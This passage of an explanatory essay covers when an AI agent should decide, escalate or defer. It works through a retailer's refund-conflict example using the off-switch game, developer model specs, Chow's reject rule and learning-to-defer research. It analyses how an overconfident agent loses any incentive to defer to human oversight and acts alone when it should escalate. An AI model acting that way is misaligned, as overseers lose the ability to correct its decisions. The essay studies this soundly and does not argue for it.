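An agent that judges actions only by their results can also have a reason to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues analyzed a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain how much the person values the action. That value is *U*, and switching off is worth zero.

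If the robot decides alone, it acts when the expected value of *U* is positive, so it can expect max(E[*U*], 0). If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so the robot can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. The second amount is never smaller, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the retailer's agent is 80% confident that the policy owner would endorse paying for the lamp. Compared with refusing, paying is worth $400 if the owner would endorse it and −$400 if not, so paying immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × $400 − 0.2 × $400 = $240. Deferring to a reviewer who always knows the right answer is worth 0.8 × $400 = $320, which is $80 more. The game leaves out the cost of asking, which would reduce that gain.

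A real reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability *r* regardless of which answer is correct, the value of deferring falls to $320 − $400*r*.

| Reviewer's error rate | Value of deferring | Gain over paying immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $320 | $80 |
| 10% | $280 | $40 |
| 20% | $240 | $0 |
| 30% | $200 | −$40 |

With these stakes, deferring stops being worthwhile once the reviewer is wrong as often as the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, but also found that the incentive to defer shrinks as the person becomes less reliable or the robot becomes more certain.

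The preferences of the person in the game define success, so that person is more like the policy owner than the supervisor on shift. A supervisor, like the agent, may have to guess what the head of operations wants and could be wrong just as often.

The game also gives a confident agent no reason to respect anyone's authority. An agent that is certain it's right expects to gain nothing by deferring, even if it's wrong. If the retailer's agent believed it was 99% likely to be right when the true figure was 80%, it would estimate the gain from a perfect reviewer at $4 instead of $80, and wouldn't think a $10 review was worth it.

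### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's reasons for wanting obedience are closer to the authority argument than to the off-switch game. *Our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy.

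The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives top priority to OpenAI's fixed "root" rules, followed by the company's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. Within a level, an instruction in a later message replaces an earlier one. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz considers the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

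This hierarchy doesn't resolve the lamp case. Both policies come from the retailer, so they have the same rank, and if they are in the same message, neither is later. If the retailer had sent them separately, the later one would prevail, and the company's priorities would depend on the order somebody pasted the documents in. The default to inaction applies only to OpenAI's own root principles. Extending it to the lamp case would mean not paying, which favors the fraud policy.

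The 2026 version has more on when to ask. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should disclose its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks first if the bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That complaint seems to apply to the invoice example, since changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud and no rule favors paying anyway. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

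Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous scenarios and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions, although declining to pay for the lamp would itself settle the conflict. The January 2026 version also covers contradictory instructions from a business. Claude should look for the best overall interpretation, and if one instruction is more cautious than the other, it should lean towards that one. It should generally avoid raising the problem with the user unless the business meant the user to see the instructions.

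For the lamp, that probably means following the fraud policy, though this is the cautious choice only for the retailer, not for a customer who is owed $400. The tiebreaker works like authority delegated in advance, except that it comes from Anthropic rather than the retailer's head of operations. On long tasks, the same version encourages Claude to find ways to ask questions without stopping work, and to reserve pauses for the moment before a destructive action.

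Anthropic reports that Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The company offers this as a sign of what the training achieves, but the comparison doesn't include a model without the training. The number of check-ins also doesn't show whether Claude asked about the right things.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, which Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes as a guide to development from 2027 onward. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. This requirement is clear enough when one rule blocks the task, but in the lamp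 case either answer goes against a rule, so the agent would also need to know whether failing the task means closing the claim or passing it to a person.

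## Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of error

Suppose for now that the agent has the authority to decide, so its only reason to ask is that it might be wrong. It can then compare the average costs of acting and asking. Let *p* be the probability that the policy owner would endorse the agent's reading, *E* the error cost and *R* the review cost.

1. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average.
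2. If it asks a reviewer who always answers correctly, the only cost is *R*.
3. Asking is therefore cheaper when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *E*.
4. Rearranging gives *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

The right-hand side of the last line is the escalation threshold. For the lamp it is 1 − 10/400, or 97.5%. At 80% confidence, acting costs 0.2 × $400 = $80 on average and asking costs $10, so the agent should escalate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%, and if it costs ten times as much, 90%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent is well calibrated.

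When an agent is choosing between two readings, asking is never worthwhile if a review costs more than half as much as an error. The agent will pick the likelier reading, so its confidence is always at least 50%, while the confidence below which it should ask is less than 50%. If a review cost $10, for example, the agent should decide a conflict over a $12 item itself.

### Chow's reject option

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the equipment made some characters hard to identify. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a cost to each possible result and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The machine could also reject a character, meaning it declined to identify it.

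*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and analyzes how errors fall as rejections rise. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) summarizes the rule as rejecting a character when the probability of the machine's best guess is below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the threshold is 1 − *c*, which is the lamp formula in different units. Researchers still use Chow's rule to define optimal rejection, as in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

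Chow's rule assigns a penalty to rejecting a character but doesn't model what happens to the character afterward. An escalated conflict goes to a person, who might also decide it wrongly.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Suppose the supervisor chooses the wrong reading 10% of the time. Asking then costs $10 for the review plus an average of 0.1 × $400 for the supervisor's errors, or $50 in total. If the supervisor's error rate is *r*, the confidence threshold for deciding alone becomes 1 − *R*/*E* − *r*, which is 87.5% for the lamp. The agent is only 80% confident, so it should still escalate, but doing so saves an average of $30 instead of $70. If the supervisor is wrong 17.5% of the time, escalating saves nothing.

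The comparison should use the supervisor's error rate on conflicts like this one, which may be much higher than their error rate on ordinary refunds. A supervisor who approves whatever the agent proposes is wrong as often as the agent, so asking costs $10 + $80 = $90, compared with $80 for not asking.

The head of operations would almost never be wrong, because they own the policy and their answer determines what counts as right. Their time presumably costs more than the supervisor's, but going straight to them is still cheaper if it costs less than $50, the total for asking the supervisor.

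### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) shows how to calculate the value of an answer before receiving it. That value is the expected improvement from being able to choose after hearing the answer. For the lamp, it equals the gain from deferring in the off-switch game, which is $80 for a perfect answer and $40 if the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time.

An answer that couldn't change the agent's action, such as proof of a fire that nobody doubts, is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

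This can also be true of advice on the disputed point itself. Suppose the agent asks a second agent that is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. If they disagree, there are two possibilities:

- The first agent is right and the second is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%.
- The first agent is wrong and the second is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%.

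The first agent should keep its original reading even after a disagreement, so it had no reason to ask. If the second agent were right 90% of the time, only the first agent would be right in 8% of cases and only the second in 18%, so the first should switch to the second's reading when they disagree.

Apart from the cost of asking, advice can't have negative value, because the agent can ignore it. But a reviewer's answer to an escalation is binding, so it is harmful to escalate to someone less reliable than the agent, even if asking has no cost.

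An answer also becomes less useful the further the agent has gone with a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing by removing information from agents' instructions and supplying it at different points during the work. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning it 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. These instructions were incomplete rather than conflicting, but the same reasoning applies to policy conflicts. Once the agent has sent the $400, learning that it should have refused helps only to the extent that the retailer can recover the money.

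### When the two errors have different costs

So far, wrongly paying and wrongly refusing have each cost $400. Suppose the retailer decides that a wrongful refusal costs $600, because the retailer also loses some of the customer's future business. Let *q* be the probability that the policy owner would endorse paying.

| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Pay | (1 − *q*) × $400 |
| Refuse | *q* × $600 |
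| Ask a reviewer who is always right | $10 |

Paying is cheapest when *q* is above 97.5%, and refusing is cheapest when *q* is below about 1.7%. Between those figures, the agent should ask. If nobody can answer and the agent has to choose, it should pay whenever *q* is above 40%, even at 45%, where refusing is more likely to be right.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the opposite example, in which a bank should refuse a card transaction even though it is probably legitimate. In Elkan's figures, refusing a legitimate transaction costs the bank $20 and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. If a $1,000 transaction is 90% likely to be legitimate, approving it loses $82 on average and refusing it loses $16.

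Elkan also warns that it's easy to make the mistake of measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. In the lamp example, every cost is relative to what the policy owner would have wanted, so a correct payment costs nothing even though $400 leaves the retailer's account. If the retailer counted that $400 as a cost when the supervisor approved the payment but not when the agent did, asking would look much more expensive than it is.

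The retailer must also decide whose losses count. If it counted only its own cash and ignored lost business, a wrongful refusal would cost it nothing, so the agent would refuse every disputed claim without asking, no matter how likely it was that the customer was owed the money.

### Horvitz's principles for acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies similar reasoning to office software. Its example is LookOut, a program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking.

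Doing nothing, asking and acting each have one value if the user wants the service and another if not. Asking usually falls between the other two. It is less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but less convenient than a wanted one made without asking. This produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. The lamp's thresholds of 1.7% and 97.5% have the same structure, with refusal in place of doing nothing.

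Several of Horvitz's 12 principles apply to escalation. Software should weigh the costs and benefits of acting under uncertainty. It should ask the user about the uncertainties that matter, but consider the cost of bothering them needlessly. This resembles Howard's requirement that an answer be worth more than it costs. Horvitz also recommended that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. For example, if LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing.

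LookOut should need more confidence before acting when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted appointment is then more disruptive, and less when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing then does more harm.

LookOut differs from the lamp case in two ways that limit the comparison. Doing nothing was fairly harmless in LookOut because users could still open the calendar themselves, but the lamp's owner can't issue the refund. LookOut also interrupted the person it was trying to help, whereas the retailer's agent interrupts a supervisor while the customer waits, so the $10 has to cover costs to both people.

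### How overconfidence moves the threshold

An agent can choose the right threshold for acting but misjudge its chance of being right. If it acts only when it believes that chance is at least 97.5%, but overstates the chance by 10 percentage points, it will act when the real chance is as low as 87.5%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that any constant bias shifts the effective threshold in this way, and that a larger bias raises the expected cost.

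When its true probability of being right is 87.5%, the overconfident agent loses $50 on average to avoid a $10 review. An agent that understates its chances by 10 points never reports more than 90% confidence, so it escalates every $400 conflict, even when it is certain to be right. This wastes at most $10 per conflict, compared with up to $40 for the overconfident agent. At these stakes, overconfidence is more expensive in a single case, though unnecessary reviews may add up if most cases are easy.

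Chow's rule is also inappropriate when the probability estimates are unreliable, as Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007) found in the experiments in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer, so the retailer would have one for paying and another for refusing.

A company can also choose the cutoff from experience. Elkan suggests this for models whose probabilities are too extreme but which rank cases in roughly the right order. If the retailer's agent was right 97.5% of the time when it reported 99% confidence, the retailer would set the cutoff at 99%. But this takes a lot of past decisions. Over 40 conflicts, an agent that is right 97.5% of the time makes one mistake on average and one that is right 95% of the time makes two, so a few dozen rulings aren't enough to distinguish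 them reliably.

### Which assumptions policy conflicts strain

The basic rule assumes that the costs are known, the agent is calibrated, the cases are independent and a right answer exists. All four assumptions are somewhat less reliable when policies conflict.

Costs can vary by case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate rejection cost for each case, and the agent compares each case with that case's threshold. The review cost may also depend on how many other requests are waiting. Unknown costs are a bigger difficulty, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge as a limitation of their model.

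Calibration is hard to check because rulings on policy conflicts are scarce. More capable models won't necessarily remove the uncertainty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases unlike anything in a model's training data from cases where the available information doesn't determine the answer. More training data can help with unfamiliar cases, but not when the deciding information is missing, as it is for the lamp.

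Assuming that cases are independent can reverse the decision to escalate. If an agent is 80% confident about a conflict over a $12 item and a review costs $10, acting costs $2.40 on average, so the agent should decide alone. But if 50 customers will raise the same conflict and the agent will give them all the same answer, acting costs $120 on average. An agent that treats each case separately will never ask for a review, even though one $10 review would settle all 50 cases if the retailer records the answer.

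The formula's weakest assumption is that a right answer exists. If the head of operations hasn't thought about fires, *p* can still be a forecast of the eventual ruling, and the arithmetic still works. If the head of operations would accept either outcome, the error cost is close to zero and the rule favors acting. The agent may still lack the authority to choose, but the formula doesn't account for that. If two policy owners would give different answers, *p* has no clear meaning until the company decides whose answer counts.

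### If the numbers are guesses

A company will have to guess at all these figures, and the 97.5% threshold is no more precise than those guesses. This matters only if plausible changes to the guesses would change the decision. For the lamp, any one figure could change a lot while the others stayed the same, and the agent should still escalate.

| Figure | Estimate | Escalate if the reviewer is always right and the figure is | Escalate if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and the figure is |
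|---|---|---|---|
| Error cost | $400 | above $50 | above $100 |
| Review cost | $10 | below $80 | below $40 |
| Agent's probability of being right | 80% | below 97.5% | below 87.5% |

Several bad estimates together can matter more than one. With the less reliable reviewer, halving the error cost to $200 and doubling the review cost to $20 makes both options cost $40. The decision to escalate the lamp is therefore fairly robust, but bad enough estimates could change it.

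*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so the agent doesn't need an exact probability. Whether its chance of being right about the lamp is 65% or 85%, it should ask.

When the expected cost of acting is close to the cost of asking, a small change in any estimate could reverse the decision, but the wrong choice would also cost less. If the disputed refund were $60, acting at 80% confidence would cost $12 on average, compared with $10 for a perfect review, so the wrong choice would waste only about $2. The loss could be much larger if an estimate is wildly wrong, for instance if the retailer has overlooked a legal penalty for refusing valid claims.

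Choosing a threshold by instinct still involves guessing at costs. Horvitz notes that a directly chosen threshold implies a set of costs, even if nobody has written them down. A company that tells its agent to escalate whenever it is less than 90% confident is treating an error as ten times as costly as a review. If a review costs $10, that threshold suits a $100 dispute but is too low for the lamp.

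A company that can't put a price on a supervisor's time could set a target instead. It could limit the average loss on the cases the system decides and have it decide as many as possible, or it could fix the share of cases the system must decide and minimize the average loss on them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system decides cases with a low expected loss and rejects those with a high one. If the retailer's supervisors could review only a few conflicts a day, they should therefore see a $400 dispute at 90% confidence, with an expected loss of $40, before a $60 dispute at 60% confidence, with an expected loss of $24.

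## Methods that learn when to abstain or defer

To use an escalation threshold, a company has to know how often its agent is right and how often its reviewers are. Machine-learning researchers have two groups of methods for learning this from past cases. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In learning to defer, a system passes a case to a person when that person is likely to do better. Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as ten labels for a photo. The lamp case fits this description if the only answers are "pay" and "refuse".

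### Selective prediction

A selective predictor combines a predictor, which picks an answer, with a selection function, which determines whether the system gives that answer or abstains. The selection function is often a threshold on the predictor's confidence. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose the head of operations has ruled on ten past conflicts, and the retailer sorts them by the agent's confidence. The last two columns of each row below show the result if the agent decides that row's conflict and every one above it, and escalates the rest.

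| Conflict | Agent's confidence | Agent's reading | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 88% | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 84% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 81% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 74% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 66% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 58% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

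A graph of the last two columns is called a risk-coverage curve. With a threshold of 80%, the agent decides seven conflicts and gets one wrong, while at 90% it decides four and gets none wrong.

Escalating more cases usually lowers the risk, but not always. If the agent escalates the ninth conflict as well as the tenth, the risk rises from 22% to 25%, because the agent had the ninth right. An agent with a perfect ranking would put its three errors at the bottom and could decide the other seven conflicts without a mistake. The curve depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration. If the agent halved all its confidence figures, it would be badly calibrated, but its curve would stay the same.

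El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and named the risk-coverage trade-off. They concentrated on noise-free problems, in which some rule from a known set is always right. A system can then avoid all errors by answering only when every rule that fits the past cases gives the same answer. An agent that worked this way would escalate the lamp case, since both readings of the fraud policy fit all the retailer's past decisions.

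Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to modern image classifiers. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the method finds a confidence threshold that keeps errors within that limit with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, the system answered almost 60% of cases. The method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label was among the system's five best guesses in at least 98% of the cases it answered. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labeled ones.

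Language models can also abstain by replying that they don't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions without a good answer, such as those with missing details or false premises. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) puts much of the blame on tests that give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Newer models may well do better. A company can also apply the threshold in separate software instead of relying on the model to abstain, but it still needs a confidence score that ranks cases sensibly.

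### Comparing the agent with a particular reviewer

Selective prediction does not account for what happens to the cases the system declines. David Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) to take into account the person who receives those cases. Researchers call this person the expert, a term that also covers volunteers who label photos online.

Suppose the retailer's agent faces two conflicts, and in each one an error costs $400 and a review costs $10. The first is about a rug that arrived late during a warehouse strike. The supervisor worked during the strike and remembers what the retailer promised its customers. The second is about a warranty, and the answer depends on how the definitions in three long documents fit together. The supervisor rarely deals with warranties.

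| | Rug | Warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of being right | 95% | 60% |
| Supervisor's chance of being right | 99% | 50% |
| Average cost if the agent decides | $20 | $160 |
| Average cost if the agent asks | $14 | $210 |

The agent should defer the rug case to the supervisor and decide the warranty case itself, even though it finds the rug case easy and the warranty case hard. A selective predictor with a 90% threshold would do the opposite. The calculation is the same as for any fallible reviewer, except that the supervisor's error rate now varies from case to case and the system has to learn it.

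Keeping the warranty is the better of the two options, but it is still a bad one because the agent will be wrong 40% of the time. The retailer should look for a reviewer who understands warranties.

### The system loss and its substitutes

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a system on past cases for which they had both the right answer and the answer the expert gave. The system has a classifier, which picks an answer, and a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the expert. They wanted to minimize the 0-1 system loss, which is the average over all cases of

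[the system keeps the case and the classifier is wrong] + [the system defers and the expert is wrong],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the system keeps six cases out of ten and gets one wrong, and the expert gets one of the other four wrong, the loss is 20%. The loss is as low as possible when the system defers exactly those cases on which the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer.

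A simpler approach is to train the classifier alone, train another model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that such a classifier can't adapt to the expert. They describe data with two groups, a classifier limited to a straight-line boundary, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and probably fits neither well. Training it together with the rejector allows it to fit the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one.

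The system loss is very hard to minimize. Developers usually train a model by making many tiny changes to its internal numbers, each in a direction that reduces the loss. But a tiny change rarely flips a decision, so the number of errors usually stays the same and gives no clue about which direction to take. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem extends beyond this training method. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find a linear classifier and rejector that together do noticeably better than a coin flip, even when a perfect pair exists.

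Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, which is a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer on the list. For the lamp, the model would divide 100% of probability among "pay", "refuse" and "defer". Its loss on a training case is

−log(probability of the right answer) − [the expert was right] × log(probability of "defer").

If the expert was wrong, only the first term counts, and training moves probability toward the right answer. If the expert was right, training also moves probability toward "defer".

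Suppose that for cases like the lamp, "pay" is right 80% of the time, another answer is right the other 20%, and the supervisor is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model's outputs are proportional to these chances. The chances add up to 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.9, so each output is the matching chance divided by 1.9.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 80% | 42% |
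| Refuse | 20% | 11% |
| Defer | 90% | 47% |

"Defer" has the highest output, so the system correctly asks the supervisor. The surrogate leads to the right decisions because dividing all the values by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A surrogate with this property is called consistent, meaning that whatever minimizes it also minimizes the system loss. This guarantee assumes that the model can represent any function, and it applies to the true averages, not to a small sample of cases.

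### Calibration and realizable consistency

A company may also want to know how likely the supervisor is to be right. With the surrogate above, it can divide the output for "defer" by one minus that output. For the lamp, 0.474 / 0.526 gives 90%. But if an imperfectly trained model puts 60% on "defer", the formula gives 150%, which is not a valid probability.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five of ten kinds of photo and guessed on the rest. The estimated probability that the expert would be right exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Their alternative method splits the problem into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each possible answer and one for whether the expert will be right, so every estimate stays between 0% and 100%. Their method is also consistent. It reduced the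 average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy from 7.58% (after they capped estimates at 100%) to 3.01%, without reducing overall accuracy.

Calibration matters here because reviews cost money. If the agent is 80% likely to be right about the lamp and the supervisor is 82% likely, a correct ranking would put the supervisor first, but the difference is too small to justify a $10 review. To account for that, the retailer needs the probabilities, not just the ranking, or has to include the $10 in the training loss, as Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows.

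Consistency also guarantees little about the limited models that people use in practice. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues therefore asked for realizable consistency, which means that minimizing the surrogate should find a classifier and rejector that make no errors if such a pair exists within the chosen model type. Neither of the earlier surrogates guarantees this. Mozannar and Sontag's, for example, penalizes the classifier for failing to learn a case even when the system rightly defers it. The 2023 surrogate adds the probability of "defer" to that of the right answer whenever the expert was right, and penalizes only a low total, so the model can favor either option.

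In one synthetic test with 1,000 noisy examples, the lowest achievable error was about 7.5%. The new surrogate's error was 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and 11.2% for an exact but much slower search. Mozannar and colleagues couldn't establish whether their surrogate was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proved that it is. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends realizable consistency to systems with several experts.

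### Choosing among several reviewers

With several experts, the system has to choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask. The best rule is to estimate each expert's chance of being right and defer to the one with the highest chance if it exceeds the classifier's. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) allows each expert to have a separate cost, made up of a penalty for errors and a fixed fee. The retailer could use this to weigh asking a supervisor against asking the head of operations, whose time costs more.

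*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extended both earlier surrogates to several experts. One surrogate divides 100% of probability among "defer to Ann", "defer to Bob" and the other answers, so a bad estimate for Ann distorts the estimate for Bob. The other avoids this because it estimates each probability separately, as a yes-or-no question. As the number of identical simulated experts rose from 4 to 20, the calibration error stayed at about 2% with separate questions and was roughly double that with shared probability. Better calibration didn't always lead to better decisions, since the shared version was more accurate with 20 experts.

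Adding experts can also cause problems in training. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that Mozannar and Sontag's approach gives a case more weight for each expert who was right about it, even if the experts are interchangeable. One proposed fix rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. That lowers the others' scores, so the system can stop consulting a specialist who is right about a few unusual cases. At the retailer, that specialist might be the one person in finance who knows the fraud policy well. Montreuil and colleagues keep the classifier's probabilities separate from the experts' and score each expert independently, which preserved rare specialists in their simulations.

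A system can also ask more than one person. Verma and colleagues select a group that is likely to include the best expert, then take a majority vote. When only one or two of ten simulated experts reliably knew the answer, this method was right about 90% of the time, compared with less than 80% for always polling the top five. Voting makes sense for labeling galaxies, but not for deciding what a retailer's policy means, because three supervisors can't overrule the head of operations.

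### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

The methods so far assume that a reviewer is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system lets the estimate of the expert's accuracy vary with time. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right in the most recent case where the system found out.

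The main test used three people who had each labeled 200 photos and whose accuracy changed a lot as they worked. The systems were trained on simulated experts with the same accuracy curves, then tested on both simulated and real answers.

| Person's accuracy over the session | Standard method, simulated answers | Recurrent method, simulated answers | Gain on the person's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
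| Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| A brief collapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Early improvement, then a partial decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The last gain is small enough to be chance. The simpler version with a score for each position did about as well as the recurrent network on simulated answers. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced the recurrent network's performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern in advance. Feedback helped more when the expert had an unexpected lapse.

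Of the 2,571 people who labeled the photos, only 18 became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of their session, and half of those had failed the attention checks. The researchers also tested the system on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. They exaggerated the fatigue because a realistic amount was too small to affect which cases the system should defer. The system's average score rose from 0.792 to 0.837, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method can evidently track large changes in reviewers, but it is less clear how often reviewers change that much.

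*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which both the available experts and their reliability change, and the system learns while it works. Such a system seems to need to defer some cases just to test its experts, because it gets feedback on an expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired supervisor, it won't detect when the supervisor recovers.

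### How well the methods fit policy conflicts

All of these methods need labeled cases, and policy conflicts provide few. The smallest real dataset that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues used had about 1,000 cases, while a retailer might get a few dozen rulings a year from its head of operations. The lamp's threshold requires the agent to be wrong in fewer than 2.5% of the conflicts it decides. To be 95% confident of that, the retailer would need the head of operations to review 119 of those decisions and find no errors.

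A recorded ruling about burned goods also settles later cases about them, so the retailer's training data would consist of settled questions, while its agent needs help with new ones. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes work on saving labels by asking only some of the experts about each training case. Each case then needs fewer labels, but this doesn't produce more cases.

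Learning to defer also requires the right answer and the reviewer's answer as separate labels, but a company's records often contain only the reviewer's. If the retailer uses the supervisor's decision as both, the supervisor will appear to be right 100% of the time. In a $400 dispute, the system will then defer whenever the agent is less than 97.5% confident, however often the supervisor is wrong, and the agent will learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. To avoid this, the head of operations could rule on a sample of cases without seeing the supervisor's answers. The sample should include some cases that the agent decided alone, because nobody has checked those.

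In medicine, researchers sometimes establish the right answer by combining opinions. For chest X-rays, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest using the consensus of at least three radiologists and sending deferred cases to a different radiologist. This is reasonable because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and several doctors are more likely to be right than one. But if five supervisors split three to two over the lamp, the majority view is only a forecast of what the head of operations would decide, and she or he can side with the other two. Recording "refuse" as the right answer would also hide the split, which is good evidence that the conflict is real.

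Mou and colleagues allow the expert to change but assume that the task stays the same, so a photo of a cat remains a photo of a cat. But rules change too. If the retailer raises its fraud limit from $300 to $500, the lamp refund no longer breaks the fraud policy, and earlier rulings about $400 refunds may be out of date. A supervisor who applies the new limit will seem to make mistakes when the retailer compares their answers with the old rulings. A system that tracks reviewers' accuracy might then ask that supervisor less often, although it should ask more often after a rule change.

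Like the threshold formula, these methods assume that a right answer already exists. If the head of operations has never thought about fires, a system can only predict the ruling, and past rulings on other subjects may be a poor guide.

The comparison between the agent and the reviewer is still useful, and the retailer can make it without training a rejector. It could count how often the supervisor's blind answers match those of the head of operations for each kind of conflict, and do the same for the agent. The resulting rates will be rough. If the supervisor matches on 12 of 20 warranty conflicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even so, the retailer would have enough evidence not to assume the supervisor is right 90% of the time when deciding whether to send them $400 warranty disputes.

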